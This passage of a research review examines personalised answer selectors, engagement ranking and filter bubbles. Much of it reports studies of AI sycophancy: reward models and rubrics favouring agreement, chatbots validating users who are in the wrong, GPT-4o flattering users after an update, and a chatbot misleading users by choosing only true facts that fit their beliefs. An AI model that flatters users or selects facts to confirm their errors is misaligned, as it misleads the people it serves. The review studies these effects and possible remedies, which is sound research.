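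Fradkin and colleagues then simulated a selector. Ten models answered each of 4,916 prompts, and the selector chose among the ten finished answers for each of 1,000 simulated users. A selector that knew only the prompt had a predicted win rate of 54% against always showing the answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model on average. A selector that also knew the user's tastes reached 65%. When all ten answers came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is closer to the usual design with one generator, the win rates were 56% and 61%.

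The selector with information about the user picked models that averaged 63 on an index of mostly technical tests, compared with 68 for models picked from the prompt alone and 70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is unclear whether personal selection sacrifices accuracy to please the user, because Fradkin and colleagues do not report how accurate the selected answers were, although their judge had scored all of them. Benchmark scores are a poor substitute because differences between models account for only 9% of the variation in judged accuracy, and the selector may have picked a weaker model's most accurate answers.

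The estimated tastes show how a selector trained on votes could favour inaccurate answers. Large errors lose many votes, as the average user picks an answer scored 7 for accuracy over one scored 3 about 73% of the time. Smaller errors matter less, as a perfect answer beats one scored 7 only 57% of the time. An answer one standard deviation longer than the other wins 60% of the time. When these effects are added together, the average user would slightly prefer a long answer scored 7 to a perfect answer of ordinary length.

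An estimated 16% of users give judged accuracy no weight. This estimate assumes that nobody prefers less accurate answers. Without that assumption, a model in which 10% of users mildly prefer less accurate answers fits the data equally well, and a model with three types of user fits better and puts 35% of users at close to zero weight. Users with zero weight may still care about accuracy but not notice errors, or the judge may have scored answers wrongly; a second judge placed answers in the same broad accuracy band 81% of the time. Whatever the reason, a selector that learned such a user's tastes from votes would ignore accuracy when choosing for them.

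The same estimates of users' tastes were used to choose the answers and to grade them, and no real person voted on the selected answers. The 65% win rate therefore assumes that the estimates are right and that the selector has an exact record of each user's tastes. When the selector had to learn those tastes from 40 simulated choices, the win rate was 60%. Arena also links few votes to the same person, so some of the apparent differences between people may be changes in one person's taste from one request to the next, which a profile would not capture.

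A user can choose an answer for its links even when the links don't help. Fradkin and colleagues also described each simulated user's tastes in Gemini's prompt, which gave a win rate of 68%. Links accounted for 42% of the gain over an answer produced without those instructions. But under the estimated tastes, a link counts the same whether or not it works, so a user who likes sources could get a higher-scoring answer with links that lead nowhere.

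### Engagement and stated preferences on Twitter

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) directly compares engagement with what users say they want. The study involved 806 American users of Twitter, now X, in February 2023. Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. For each participant, the researchers collected the top ten tweets from this ranking and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

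Users rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological list, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the political ones 0.18 standard deviations lower. The engagement-ranked tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and the political ones showed more hostility towards the other side. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site, so it increased use while selecting political tweets that users rated lower.

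The differences in stated preference are small, and participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. A quick survey answer is only a rough measure of what someone would endorse on reflection. The audit applies to selectors only by analogy, because Twitter chose among existing posts by many people, while a selector chooses among answers that one model wrote to the same request.

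Some kinds of engagement match people's values better than others. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values expressed in posts, such as tradition or caring, with the values that 715 American X users said they held. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values (average correlation 0.30). Posts that the algorithm promoted tended to go against them (−0.15), although a repeat of the study found a slight match for Republicans. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but their replies showed almost no such match, possibly because people use replies to argue. X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a like, which may explain why the algorithm promotes posts that go against users' values. This explanation is tentative,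 since the data on individual behaviour cover only 961 actions by 149 people.

Chatbot users normally continue a conversation by writing another message, so doing so doesn't necessarily signal disagreement. But a user who writes again because the answer was wrong produces the same "kept talking" label as one who enjoyed the answer. Chai's label for requesting a new reply identifies some of these cases, but misses those where the user types a complaint.

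### Accurate predictions and better output

Even a reward model that accurately predicts the right target may not improve what users see. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, built a test from researchers' abstracts and paper titles. They first measured how often each reward model could tell a researcher's own title from that of a similar paper. They then used each model to guide a language model as it wrote a title, and measured how many words that title shared with the researcher's own.

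With a seven-billion-parameter generator, titles scored 46.0 whether they were guided by a general reward model that was right 85% of the time or a personal one that was right 66% of the time. Titles generated without a reward model scored 45.5. Another personal reward model, also right 85% of the time, led to an average score of only 41.1, with large differences between runs, yet it rated its own results above the unguided titles 96% of the time. Adding relevant examples of the user's past preferences to the prompt gave the highest score, 48.9.

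This evidence applies only in part to selectors, because Rezk and colleagues used the reward models to guide each word. Models trained on complete titles therefore had to score unfinished ones, whereas a selector scores finished candidates. The researchers did not test best-of-N, which they considered too slow for personalised writing. Still, a selector can rank most pairs of answers correctly and pick the wrong top answer, as Meta's ad ranker did. Accuracy on test pairs is therefore no substitute for using a measure other than the selector's own score to check the answers it picks.

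### Whether overriding users' choices is paternalistic

One reply to these concerns is that people are entitled to what they choose. On this view, if a user prefers encouraging answers about trading, a company that shows cautious ones for the user's own good is treating an adult like a child. Economists also have a long tradition of trusting behaviour over surveys. Milli and colleagues note that what people say may not predict what they do, or may reflect what they think the researcher wants to hear.

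This reply does little to defend selection for engagement. Participants in the Twitter audit said they did not want many of the political tweets, so ranking by their answers would respect their judgement. A selector's user also usually makes no choice, because the system predicts which answer they would pick and hides the others. Respect for choice would better support showing several answers or letting users decide what the selector should optimize for.

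The charge applies more strongly to the view, held by Kleinberg and colleagues, that the reflective self is the real one. Someone who enjoys an hour of idle chat and later says they should have been reading may be expressing guilt rather than a truer preference. The charge is strongest when a developer trains the selector to choose what it thinks will benefit users, even when that conflicts with what they have said they want. Reasonable people accept different risks, and a company can be wrong about what is good for a stranger. A user who understands the odds of trading and wants help with a plan could fairly object if the selector kept choosing responses that discouraged them.

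An estimated 46% of Arena users dislike emoji, and a selector can follow that taste. But users who give accuracy no weight in their votes have not asked for false answers, so a selector can prefer the accurate candidate without overriding any wish they have expressed.

Following stated preferences also has drawbacks. When Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets by participants' answers, anger and partisanship fell, but mostly because the new order contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Putting the less hostile tweets first when a participant rated several equally greatly reduced hostile content without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side.

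A selector could use the same kind of tie-break, choosing the most accurate of the candidates that a user would like about equally. The operator would still have to decide how close scores must be to count as equal. In the share-trading example, the encouraging answer scored 0.71 and the best cautious one 0.64. The selector would follow the user's apparent preference if the margin were 0.05, but would choose the more accurate answer if it were 0.10.

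## Sycophancy in selected answers

A selector trained on people's choices may learn to favour answers that agree with them. Agreement is often right, as when a user writes that index funds usually charge lower fees than actively managed funds. But a good answer would correct a user who writes that last year's best-performing shares are a safe bet for this year. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement. An answer is sycophantic if it endorses a user's claim, preference or self-image when the user needs a correction or a caveat.

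The team, based at Meta, grades the claim and the answer separately. A claim may be valid, false, unsupported, contested, or a matter of faith or personal experience. The team rates the answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. An answer counts as sycophantic only if it fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting, so leaving out a serious problem can be sycophantic. An answer can also flatter a user while contradicting them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of replying "You did what's right for you" to someone who has just admitted doing wrong.

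Matching a user's style is different from sycophancy. A selector that learns a user likes short, blunt answers may still choose a short, blunt correction. In practice, researchers find the two hard to separate. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the common tests and warned that those which describe a user to the model may count ordinary personalisation as sycophancy. For example, such a test might count suggesting lentils to a vegetarian as sycophantic.

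The case for expecting sycophancy from a profile-based selector rests on four premises:

1. People tend to choose answers that agree with them.
2. A scoring model trained on those choices learns to give agreement a high score.
3. The user profile shows the selector which view to agree with.
4. Nothing later in the process corrects the result.

### How strongly people prefer agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded answers from three large collections of human comparisons. Chatbot Arena contains votes from the Arena website. In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected, crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two responses. Community Alignment contains comparisons by annotators from five countries. The table shows how often the preferred answer was more or less agreeable than the rejected one.

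| Dataset | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

When two answers differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Some of this preference was warranted because users sometimes made valid factual claims. In those cases, the gap in favor of the more agreeable answer was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The preference for unwarranted agreement varied across datasets. For false claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, while Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

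One possible reason is that Arena voters judge replies to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes feedback more sycophantic, because people who hold a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it. A selector that learns from its users' choices always gets feedback from people judging replies to their own messages. The comparison is consistent with the conjecture but does not confirm it, because the datasets also differ in other ways.

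Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments, with 2,405 participants in total, on how sycophantic replies affect people. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict where an online community had judged them to be at fault, and read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. Participants who got sycophantic replies rated them as better, trusted the source more and were more inclined to use it again. They also became more convinced they were in the right, by about 25% in the live chat and by 43% and 62% in the imagined conflicts. Their willingness to apologise or make amends fell by 10% in the live chat and by 21% and 28% in the imagined conflicts.

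Each participant saw only one kind of reply, so these experiments show that people rate agreement highly but don't show that they would pick it over a correction placed next to it. A selector's users likewise see only one answer, which they may give a thumbs up. The subject matter also helps to reconcile the two studies, because Cheng and colleagues asked about personal conflicts, which are close to the category in which Arena voters most favoured unwarranted agreement.

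One of the experiments also varied the reply's tone, which was either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Tone did not significantly affect how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. The harm came from the content, so a selector could in principle match a user's preferred tone without causing that harm.

Even a weak preference can have a large effect once a selector acts on it. Suppose two candidates differ only in whether they agree with the user, and people choose the one that agrees 59% of the time. A selector that has learned this preference correctly will score that answer slightly higher and show it every time. Real candidates also differ in length, clarity and accuracy, and these differences will often outweigh agreement.

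### What scoring models learn

To test whether reward models reward agreement, Shapira and colleagues added a mistaken belief to factual questions, as in "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they had a language model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, and these are the questions on which best-of-N increases sycophancy.

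The premise is therefore true for a large minority of questions. On the rest, a selector built from these reward models would give more truthful answers than the generator alone. The result also depends on the generator. Shapira and colleagues used equal numbers of endorsing and correcting answers, but a generator that knows the facts may almost never endorse the mistake, so the selector would rarely have an endorsing answer to pick.

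Their theory explains how people's choices produce this tilt. Let P be the chance that people prefer a given agreeing answer to a given correcting one. If the reward model can represent people's preferences exactly, agreeing answers get the higher average score when this quantity is positive:

`B = average of log( P / (1 − P) ), over all pairs of an agreeing and a correcting answer`

Agreeing answers can score lower on average than a correcting answer even when people prefer most of them to it. In an invented example, people compare one correcting answer with ten agreeing ones. They prefer each of nine agreeing answers to the correction 60% of the time, but prefer the tenth, which is absurd, only 1% of the time. The score differences are 0.405 for each of the nine and −4.595 for the tenth, so B is about −0.09 and the agreeing answers score lower on average. A selector choosing from all eleven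 would still show one of the nine. A count based on average scores, like the 30 to 40% figure, can therefore miss questions where the selector would show an agreeing answer.

Some scoring systems, such as *P-GenRM*, follow a rubric written by a language model. To test what such rubrics reward, Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write them for 20 appealing values, such as supportiveness and empathy. The request did not mention agreement, but in the rubric for social harmony, Claude told the judge to favour answers that avoid "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

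The team then trained a three-billion-parameter model with each rubric, and again with a rubric that rewarded the opposite value. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained for the appealing values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, against 36.9% for their opposites. The difference was small but in the same direction for all 20 values. The researchers had chosen these values because they seemed likely to cause trouble. Among 20 values picked at random, some increased inappropriate agreement relative to their opposites and others reduced it.

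### What a profile adds

When a user states a view in the question, a selector can pick an answer that agrees with it without using a profile. The profile matters more when the question is neutral, for example if a user asks whether to quit a job and trade shares.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether a model's political explanations move towards a user's views when it has the user's conversation history. Thirty-eight American students used a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked two models to explain one policy the government could adopt on a topic such as immigration, with and without a student's history. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their own politics on a four-point scale. The history made no overall difference to the ratings, but when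 a model could accurately infer a student's politics, its explanations moved a quarter to half a point towards the student's views.

The same study measured agreement in personal advice. The researchers rewrote ten posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, then counted how often a model's reply did not suggest any fault on the writer's part. Without information about the user, this happened in 30% of replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 36% from Claude Sonnet 4 and 73% from GPT 4.1 Mini. Adding a memory profile condensed from a student's conversations raised these rates by an estimated 45, 33 and 16 percentage points, respectively. The full conversations raised them by only 12, 2 and 4 points, which suggests that the instruction to personalise that accompanied the profile caused much of the larger increase. Neither the profile nor the conversations changed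 GPT 5.1's rate significantly.

In a larger test with invented users, Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw unwarranted agreement, each suited to a particular persona, and sent them to 14 models. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the matching persona just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. Agreement rose in all 14 models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference, so the content of the profile mattered. The effect shrank to 2.42 points when a long technical conversation came between the profile and the message.

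*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger figure. Its abstract gives an average "degradation" of 61.7% in sycophantic bias across the 13 models tested on its benchmark, PRISK. A language model rated how far each answer drifted towards the user's preferences compared with a general answer, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale on which 100 means no drift. The average score fell from about 87 with no user information to 25 with a profile and retrieved memories. The reported 61.7% is this drop in points, not the share of answers that were sycophantic or an increase in that share.

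Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of that drift may be harmless or useful, so the warning from Batzner and colleagues applies here. A result for Gemini 2.5 Flash is easier to interpret. The model sided with users who were clearly at fault 67.5% of the time without a profile, and the rate rose by 19.5% (presumably percentage points) when it had one.

In another PRISK experiment, the researchers reversed the preference recorded in the profile, and 94.8% of the answers switched to the opposite side. They also reran 1,000 questions that had produced sycophantic answers, using 20 different sets of user information. The sycophancy was a general tendency in 57.8% of cases and depended on a specific profile in only 5.5%. A profile can therefore determine which side an answer takes on matters of preference, but much of the sycophancy would occur with almost any profile.

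Stored memories have a similar effect. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots with four kinds of memory system and scored how well they resisted users' false statements, with 100 meaning complete resistance. GPT-4o-mini scored 81 without memory and between 38 and 44 with it. The models gave each word of retrieved memory more than twice as much attention as each word of the user's question, which may be why the memories had so much influence.

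All four studies put the user information in the generator's prompt, and none tested a selector. A selector's effect would depend on the generator's base rate. In the tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the rate of inappropriate agreement without a profile ranged from 0.18% for one model to 47.88% for another. If those rates applied equally to every question, a selector that always favoured agreement among eight candidates would return an inappropriately agreeing answer at most 1.4% of the time with the first model and 99.5% with the second. A selector that always favoured correction would almost eliminate such answers with both models. A selector could therefore raise or lower the rate, by far more than 7 points or by almost nothing.

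A selector also may not use the profile much. Ma and colleagues' small ranker chose almost as well when given another user's profile. A selector trained on choices about opinions and personal advice might learn to depend on the profile much more, but nobody has published that experiment yet.

### Whether anything corrects the result

The best-documented case of sycophancy in a commercial product involved the training of a generator, not a selector. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together these changes weakened its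 primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Several checks before the release could have stopped the update. The model did well on automated tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. When user ratings have helped make a model sycophantic, the sycophancy will tend to improve its results in a trial that measures whether users like it.

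By Sunday, April 27, after the release, OpenAI had seen that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI also said that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block launches over similar problems. The premise that nothing corrects the result was therefore true only of the checks before release.

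Sycophancy caused by a selector would be easier to fix than GPT-4o's, since the operator could switch the selector off and show one of the generator's answers at random, but it might be harder to notice. GPT-4o's behaviour changed for all users at once, and they could compare examples in public. A selector might flatter only some users, each about something different, so no single pattern would stand out.

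Users are unlikely to correct the sycophancy, because participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues trusted the sycophantic chatbot more. Asking the model to check itself helps somewhat. When Wang and colleagues had models consider whether the user information was needed before answering, GPT-5.4-mini's score for resisting sycophancy rose from 20.3 to 48.0, still far below its score of 99.5 with no user information.

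OpenAI's response also points to a difficulty with personalisation as a remedy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that a single default personality cannot suit 500 million weekly users. It also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback (quoted in Willison, 2025). A selector for each user would avoid the single default, but if it learned from thumbs-up ratings, it would repeat the overreliance on short-term feedback. OpenAI added that user memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

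### Misleading a user with true statements

Requiring every candidate to be accurate does not solve the problem of sycophancy. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) show why with a mathematical model in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. Their simulated user is perfectly rational and updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The user wants to know whether vaccines are safe, and in the model they are.

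In each round of conversation, the user states an opinion with a probability equal to their current belief in it. The chatbot then looks up two facts and mentions one of them, and the user updates their belief. Vaccines are safe in this example, so each fact suggests that they are safe with probability 3/5 and that they are dangerous (as a report of a severe allergic reaction might) with probability 2/5. If vaccines were dangerous, these probabilities would be reversed. An impartial chatbot picks the fact at random. A truthful but sycophantic chatbot picks a fact that supports the opinion the user has just stated, if either does.

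Suppose the user starts at 50% and says that vaccines are dangerous. An impartial chatbot would mention a fact supporting this 40% of the time. The sycophantic chatbot can do so unless both facts point towards safety:

`chance of a confirming fact = 1 − (3/5)² = 64%`

The user assumes that the chatbot picked the fact at random, and so updates as follows:

`new belief in danger = (0.5 × 3/5) / (0.5 × 3/5 + 0.5 × 2/5) = 60%`

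With 60% confidence that vaccines are dangerous, the user is more likely to say so next time, and the chatbot will again look for a fact to support that belief. If both facts had suggested that vaccines are safe, the chatbot would have had to report one of them, and the user's confidence would have fallen to 40%.

The same arithmetic gives a tipping point at 71% belief in danger. When the user voices the false belief, the chatbot confirms it 64% of the time and contradicts it 36% of the time. When the user voices the true one, the chatbot confirms it 84% of the time. If these rates are weighted by how often the user voices each belief, the average step is towards the truth below the tipping point and away from it above. Three more facts supporting the false belief than contradicting it are enough to take a user from 50% past this point.

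Choosing between two facts is best-of-N with N equal to 2. With eight true facts to choose from, the chatbot could confirm the false belief 98% of the time, and the tipping point would fall to 51%. Users would then move further in whichever direction they already leaned. A profile that the system did not update could make this worse. Suppose the selector always chose facts to support a recorded belief that vaccines are dangerous, whatever the user said. Even with two facts per round, a user who started at 50% would reach 99% certainty after about 43 rounds on average. These last figures come from extending the model of Chandra and colleagues and are not among their results.

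Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of several levels of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of a false belief. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half of the conversations with one that was always sycophantic and could invent facts. Restricting the chatbot to true facts lowered the rate, but it stayed above the impartial chatbot's rate even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic.

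They then warned the user, who now knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its facts but has to estimate from the conversation how often it does so. In the example above, a user who knew that the chatbot always selected its facts this way would raise their belief to only 57% after a confirming fact and lower it to 31% after a contradicting one. Warned users reached false certainty much less often than unwarned users, but still more often than users of an impartial chatbot. Chatbots that selected true facts misled warned users more often than chatbots that invented facts, probably because carefully chosen facts leave fewer signs of bias. Some of the remaining increases are small, but a small risk across a billion users would still affect many people.

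The model leaves out much of real life, including other sources of information and people's ability to ask a chatbot for the opposing case. An experiment with people in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) supports the basic mechanism. The 557 participants tried to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. Over three rounds, participants stated their best guess and an AI system gave them another set.

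With an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot, 5.9% of participants found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5.4 points on a 100-point scale. A chatbot instructed to give examples that fitted each person's guess had almost the same effect. When participants instead got random sets of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, and average confidence fell by 56.8 points as their first guesses failed. All the examples obeyed the rule, so the selection of true examples misled people. The size of the effect may not carry over to beliefs that people care about, because the task was abstract, participants had nothing at stake, and more people in the random group dropped out before the final confidence rating.

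Real advice can be selective in the same way, without containing any false statements. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), an earlier version of the study by Cheng and colleagues, reports that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in a conflict or to consider that person's point of view.

### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a user's false belief:

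`r_corrected(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · A(x, y)`

A(x, y) is 1 if the answer endorses the user's view and 0 if it does not, and λ is the size of the penalty. The penalty applies only to requests in which the user's view is false, so it leaves warranted agreement alone. For reward-based training of a generator, they prove that the following value is the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy:

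`λ = max{ 0, (1/β) · log( m_agree / m_correct ) }`

Here β is how strongly training optimizes for reward, and each m is the average of e^(β·r) over the agreeing or the correcting answers. In the simplest case, agreeing answers have the same distribution of scores as correcting ones, shifted up by 0.07, and λ is 0.07. Subtracting λ from the agreeing answers' scores removes their advantage. In this case the penalty would also work for a selector, which would then pick agreeing answers as often as the generator produces them, however many candidates there are. If correcting answers already score higher, λ is zero and the scores don't change.

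Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but they cite an earlier study by Papadatos and Freedman, who found that subtracting a measure of agreement from the score reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. With a profile-based selector, the advantage of answers that agree with the user may differ from user to user, so a single value of λ could be too small for some users and too large for others.

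The larger difficulty is that the penalty needs a reliable detector of agreement. People often imply their views, and a neutral answer can be hard to tell from a mild endorsement. Selection makes the detector's mistakes matter more, because an agreeing answer that the detector misses keeps its high score. Suppose the first user in the share-trading example claims to have a system that cannot lose, and the selector strongly favours encouragement. Without a penalty, the selector picks an encouraging answer 66% of the time with eight candidates. If the detector catches nine out of ten encouraging answers, only one candidate in 80 is encouraging and undetected. The selector then picks an encouraging answer about 10% of the time with eight candidates, which is below the generator's base rate of 12.5%, but 55% of the time with 64 candidates.

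Missing one case in ten is a realistic error rate. The grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used matched human judgements on 92 to 93% of examples, and the one used by Jain and colleagues matched them on 81.5%. The Meta team had also labelled the false claims in its test messages in advance. A live selector would have to identify false claims itself, and if it wrongly judged a claim false, it would penalise an answer for agreeing with a user who was right. Checking every candidate with a large model would also cancel a small selector's speed advantage.

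Another approach is to limit what the profile can influence. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving it out when a task calls for factual correction. A selector could also score each candidate's substance without the profile, then use the profile only to choose among the best ones by tone, length or layout. Even then, tone and substance may be linked in the candidates. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that training language models to sound warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. If a generator's warmest answers are also the ones that agree most with the user, a selector that follows the user's taste for warmth will still favor agreement.

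## Filter bubbles and the narrowing of what people see

A selector could keep every answer accurate and free of flattery and still show a person only a small part of what the generator can produce. A filter bubble is a narrowing of what a person sees that comes from a system's personal selection rather than from the person's own search. Eli Pariser popularised the term in a 2011 book. As Albert, Leysen and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?*, point out, Pariser used it for several different worries, including fewer chance discoveries and stronger confirmation bias. Three other ideas often get mixed up with it:

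| Term | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Filter bubble | A system's personal selection shows someone less variety | A selector never shows one user an answer in favour of trading |
| Selective exposure | People choose information that fits their views | A user asks only for success stories about traders |
| Echo chamber | A group shuts out and discredits other voices | A traders' forum mocks anyone who mentions losses |
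| General sameness | Everyone gets the same limited range | A generator gives all users the same three savings tips |

The definition of an echo chamber here follows *Recommendation with Generative Models* (2024), but other researchers use the term for filter bubbles too.

To find a filter bubble, a researcher has to compare what a person sees with what the same person would have seen without personal selection. A political lean in the recommendations is not enough evidence. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* reported a left lean, and *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* reported a Republican skew. Both studies used bots (automated accounts that imitate users). These leans are not filter bubbles to the extent that all users of a platform get the same one.

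Narrowing also differs from tilting. In the share-trading example, a selector that always favours encouragement raises its share from one answer in eight to 66% for the first user. That mix is more even than the generator's own, so Shannon entropy, a standard measure of variety, rises from 0.54 to 0.93 bits. The second user sees almost nothing but caution, and entropy falls to almost zero. The first user's answers have become riskier and the second user's have become narrower, so a study that measures only tilt or only variety can miss one of these changes.

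Albert and colleagues analysed 40 empirical studies and found that researchers use "filter bubble" to mean narrower recommendations, narrower user behaviour or stronger preferences. Only the first is strictly about what people are shown, and evidence that recommendations have narrowed does not establish that anyone's beliefs have changed.

### The feedback loop

A selector that keeps learning from its user chooses its own training data. It adjusts its scores based on how the user responds to the answers it shows, so it learns nothing about the candidates it holds back.

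Suppose a user often asks about investing, and every pool contains some answers about picking shares and some about index funds. The user would like 60% of the answers about shares and 80% of those about funds. The selector starts with no information and estimates the user's liking for each kind of answer as:

`estimate = (likes + 1) / (times shown + 2)`

Both estimates start at 0.50, and ties go to shares. One possible run looks like this:

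| Round | Shown | Response | Estimate for shares | Estimate for funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shares | Liked | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Shares | Liked | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Shares | Not liked | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Shares | Liked | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 5 | Shares | Not liked | 0.57 | 0.50 |

If this continues for 100 rounds with 60 likes, the estimate for shares settles at 0.60, which is correct. Its margin of uncertainty (one standard deviation) shrinks from 0.17 after five rounds to 0.05. The estimate for funds is still the initial guess, although the user would have liked funds more. This outcome depends on luck. If the user had disliked the first answer about shares, the estimate for shares would have dropped to 0.33 and the selector would have tried funds. With these numbers, the chance that the selector never tries funds is one in three.

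Now suppose the system picks a kind of answer at random in one round out of five, which is called exploration. In round 6 it happens to show an answer about funds, and the user likes it. The estimate for funds rises to 0.67, above the 0.57 for shares, so the selector starts to choose funds more often. Once it has settled on funds, the user sees them in nine rounds out of ten. Exploration has corrected the mistake, but the answers the user sees are nearly as uniform as before.

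In this example the user's tastes stay fixed. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when tastes respond to what the system shows. In their simulations, the user has an interest μ in each item and clicks on it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). Each time an item is shown, interest in it rises by a small amount δ if the user clicks and falls by δ otherwise. An item with μ = 1 initially has a 73% chance of a click. If δ is 0.01 and interest changes by its expected amount at each showing, that chance reaches about 83% after 100 showings and 99% after 500.

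Jiang and colleagues call this drift to extremes degeneration. They prove that, under mild conditions, it happens to a user's interest in any item the system keeps showing, so the recommender can only speed it up or slow it down. They also simulated a catalogue of 100 items, shown five at a time. Four of their five recommenders soon narrowed to the five items whose appeal grew fastest with exposure. Interests still drifted under the fifth, which picked items at random, but more slowly.

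A little random noise in an otherwise perfect recommender made users' interests drift faster, because it helped the system find the items that shifted those interests most. Larger amounts of noise slowed the drift. The best remedy was to combine exploration with a steady supply of new items, so that no single item had to appear repeatedly.

A generator writes new candidates for every request, but they may not be new items in this theory's sense. An item can also be a category, so a hundred differently worded answers in favour of picking shares can count as one item shown a hundred times.

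The theory assumes that exposure strengthens or weakens interest without limit, whereas people also get bored. It explains how a feedback loop could narrow what someone sees, but only observation can show whether this happens in practice.

### Automated accounts on YouTube

A viewing record alone does not show what a person would have watched without recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, with 125 real viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans. Most of the histories came from people who watched far-right channels, and 32 came from people who watched mainly centrist news.

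For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the person's actual next 60 videos. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations: one took the top video in the sidebar, one took a random video from the sidebar, and one took a random video from the homepage.

The bots that followed YouTube's recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than the ones the person watched, the opposite of what would have happened if YouTube had been pulling people towards extremes. The difference was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right viewing, by about half to three-quarters of a standard deviation for every 20 additional far-right videos among the first 60.

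In another experiment, the team trained bots on far-right histories and then switched them to a centrist's videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 of the centrist's videos, whether the earlier history was 30 or 120 videos long. The homepage changed more slowly, and a few far-right videos still appeared there after 90 of the centrist's videos.

This is strong evidence that YouTube was not radicalising its viewers in early 2023, at least on desktop computers. It is weaker evidence about filter bubbles, because Hosseinmardi and colleagues measured how partisan the videos were on average, and a feed of only centrist news would score as moderate despite being very narrow. YouTube had also presumably recommended some of the videos in people's own histories, so the comparison with "own choice" partly reflects the recommender's influence.

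Results from bots on short-video platforms are less reassuring. In *PersonaAct* (2026), AI agents that imitated particular users opened new accounts on the Chinese platform Bilibili, and the variety of recommended videos fell as the agents kept watching. Some decline is expected, because a new account has no history and the platform has to start with a broad mix.

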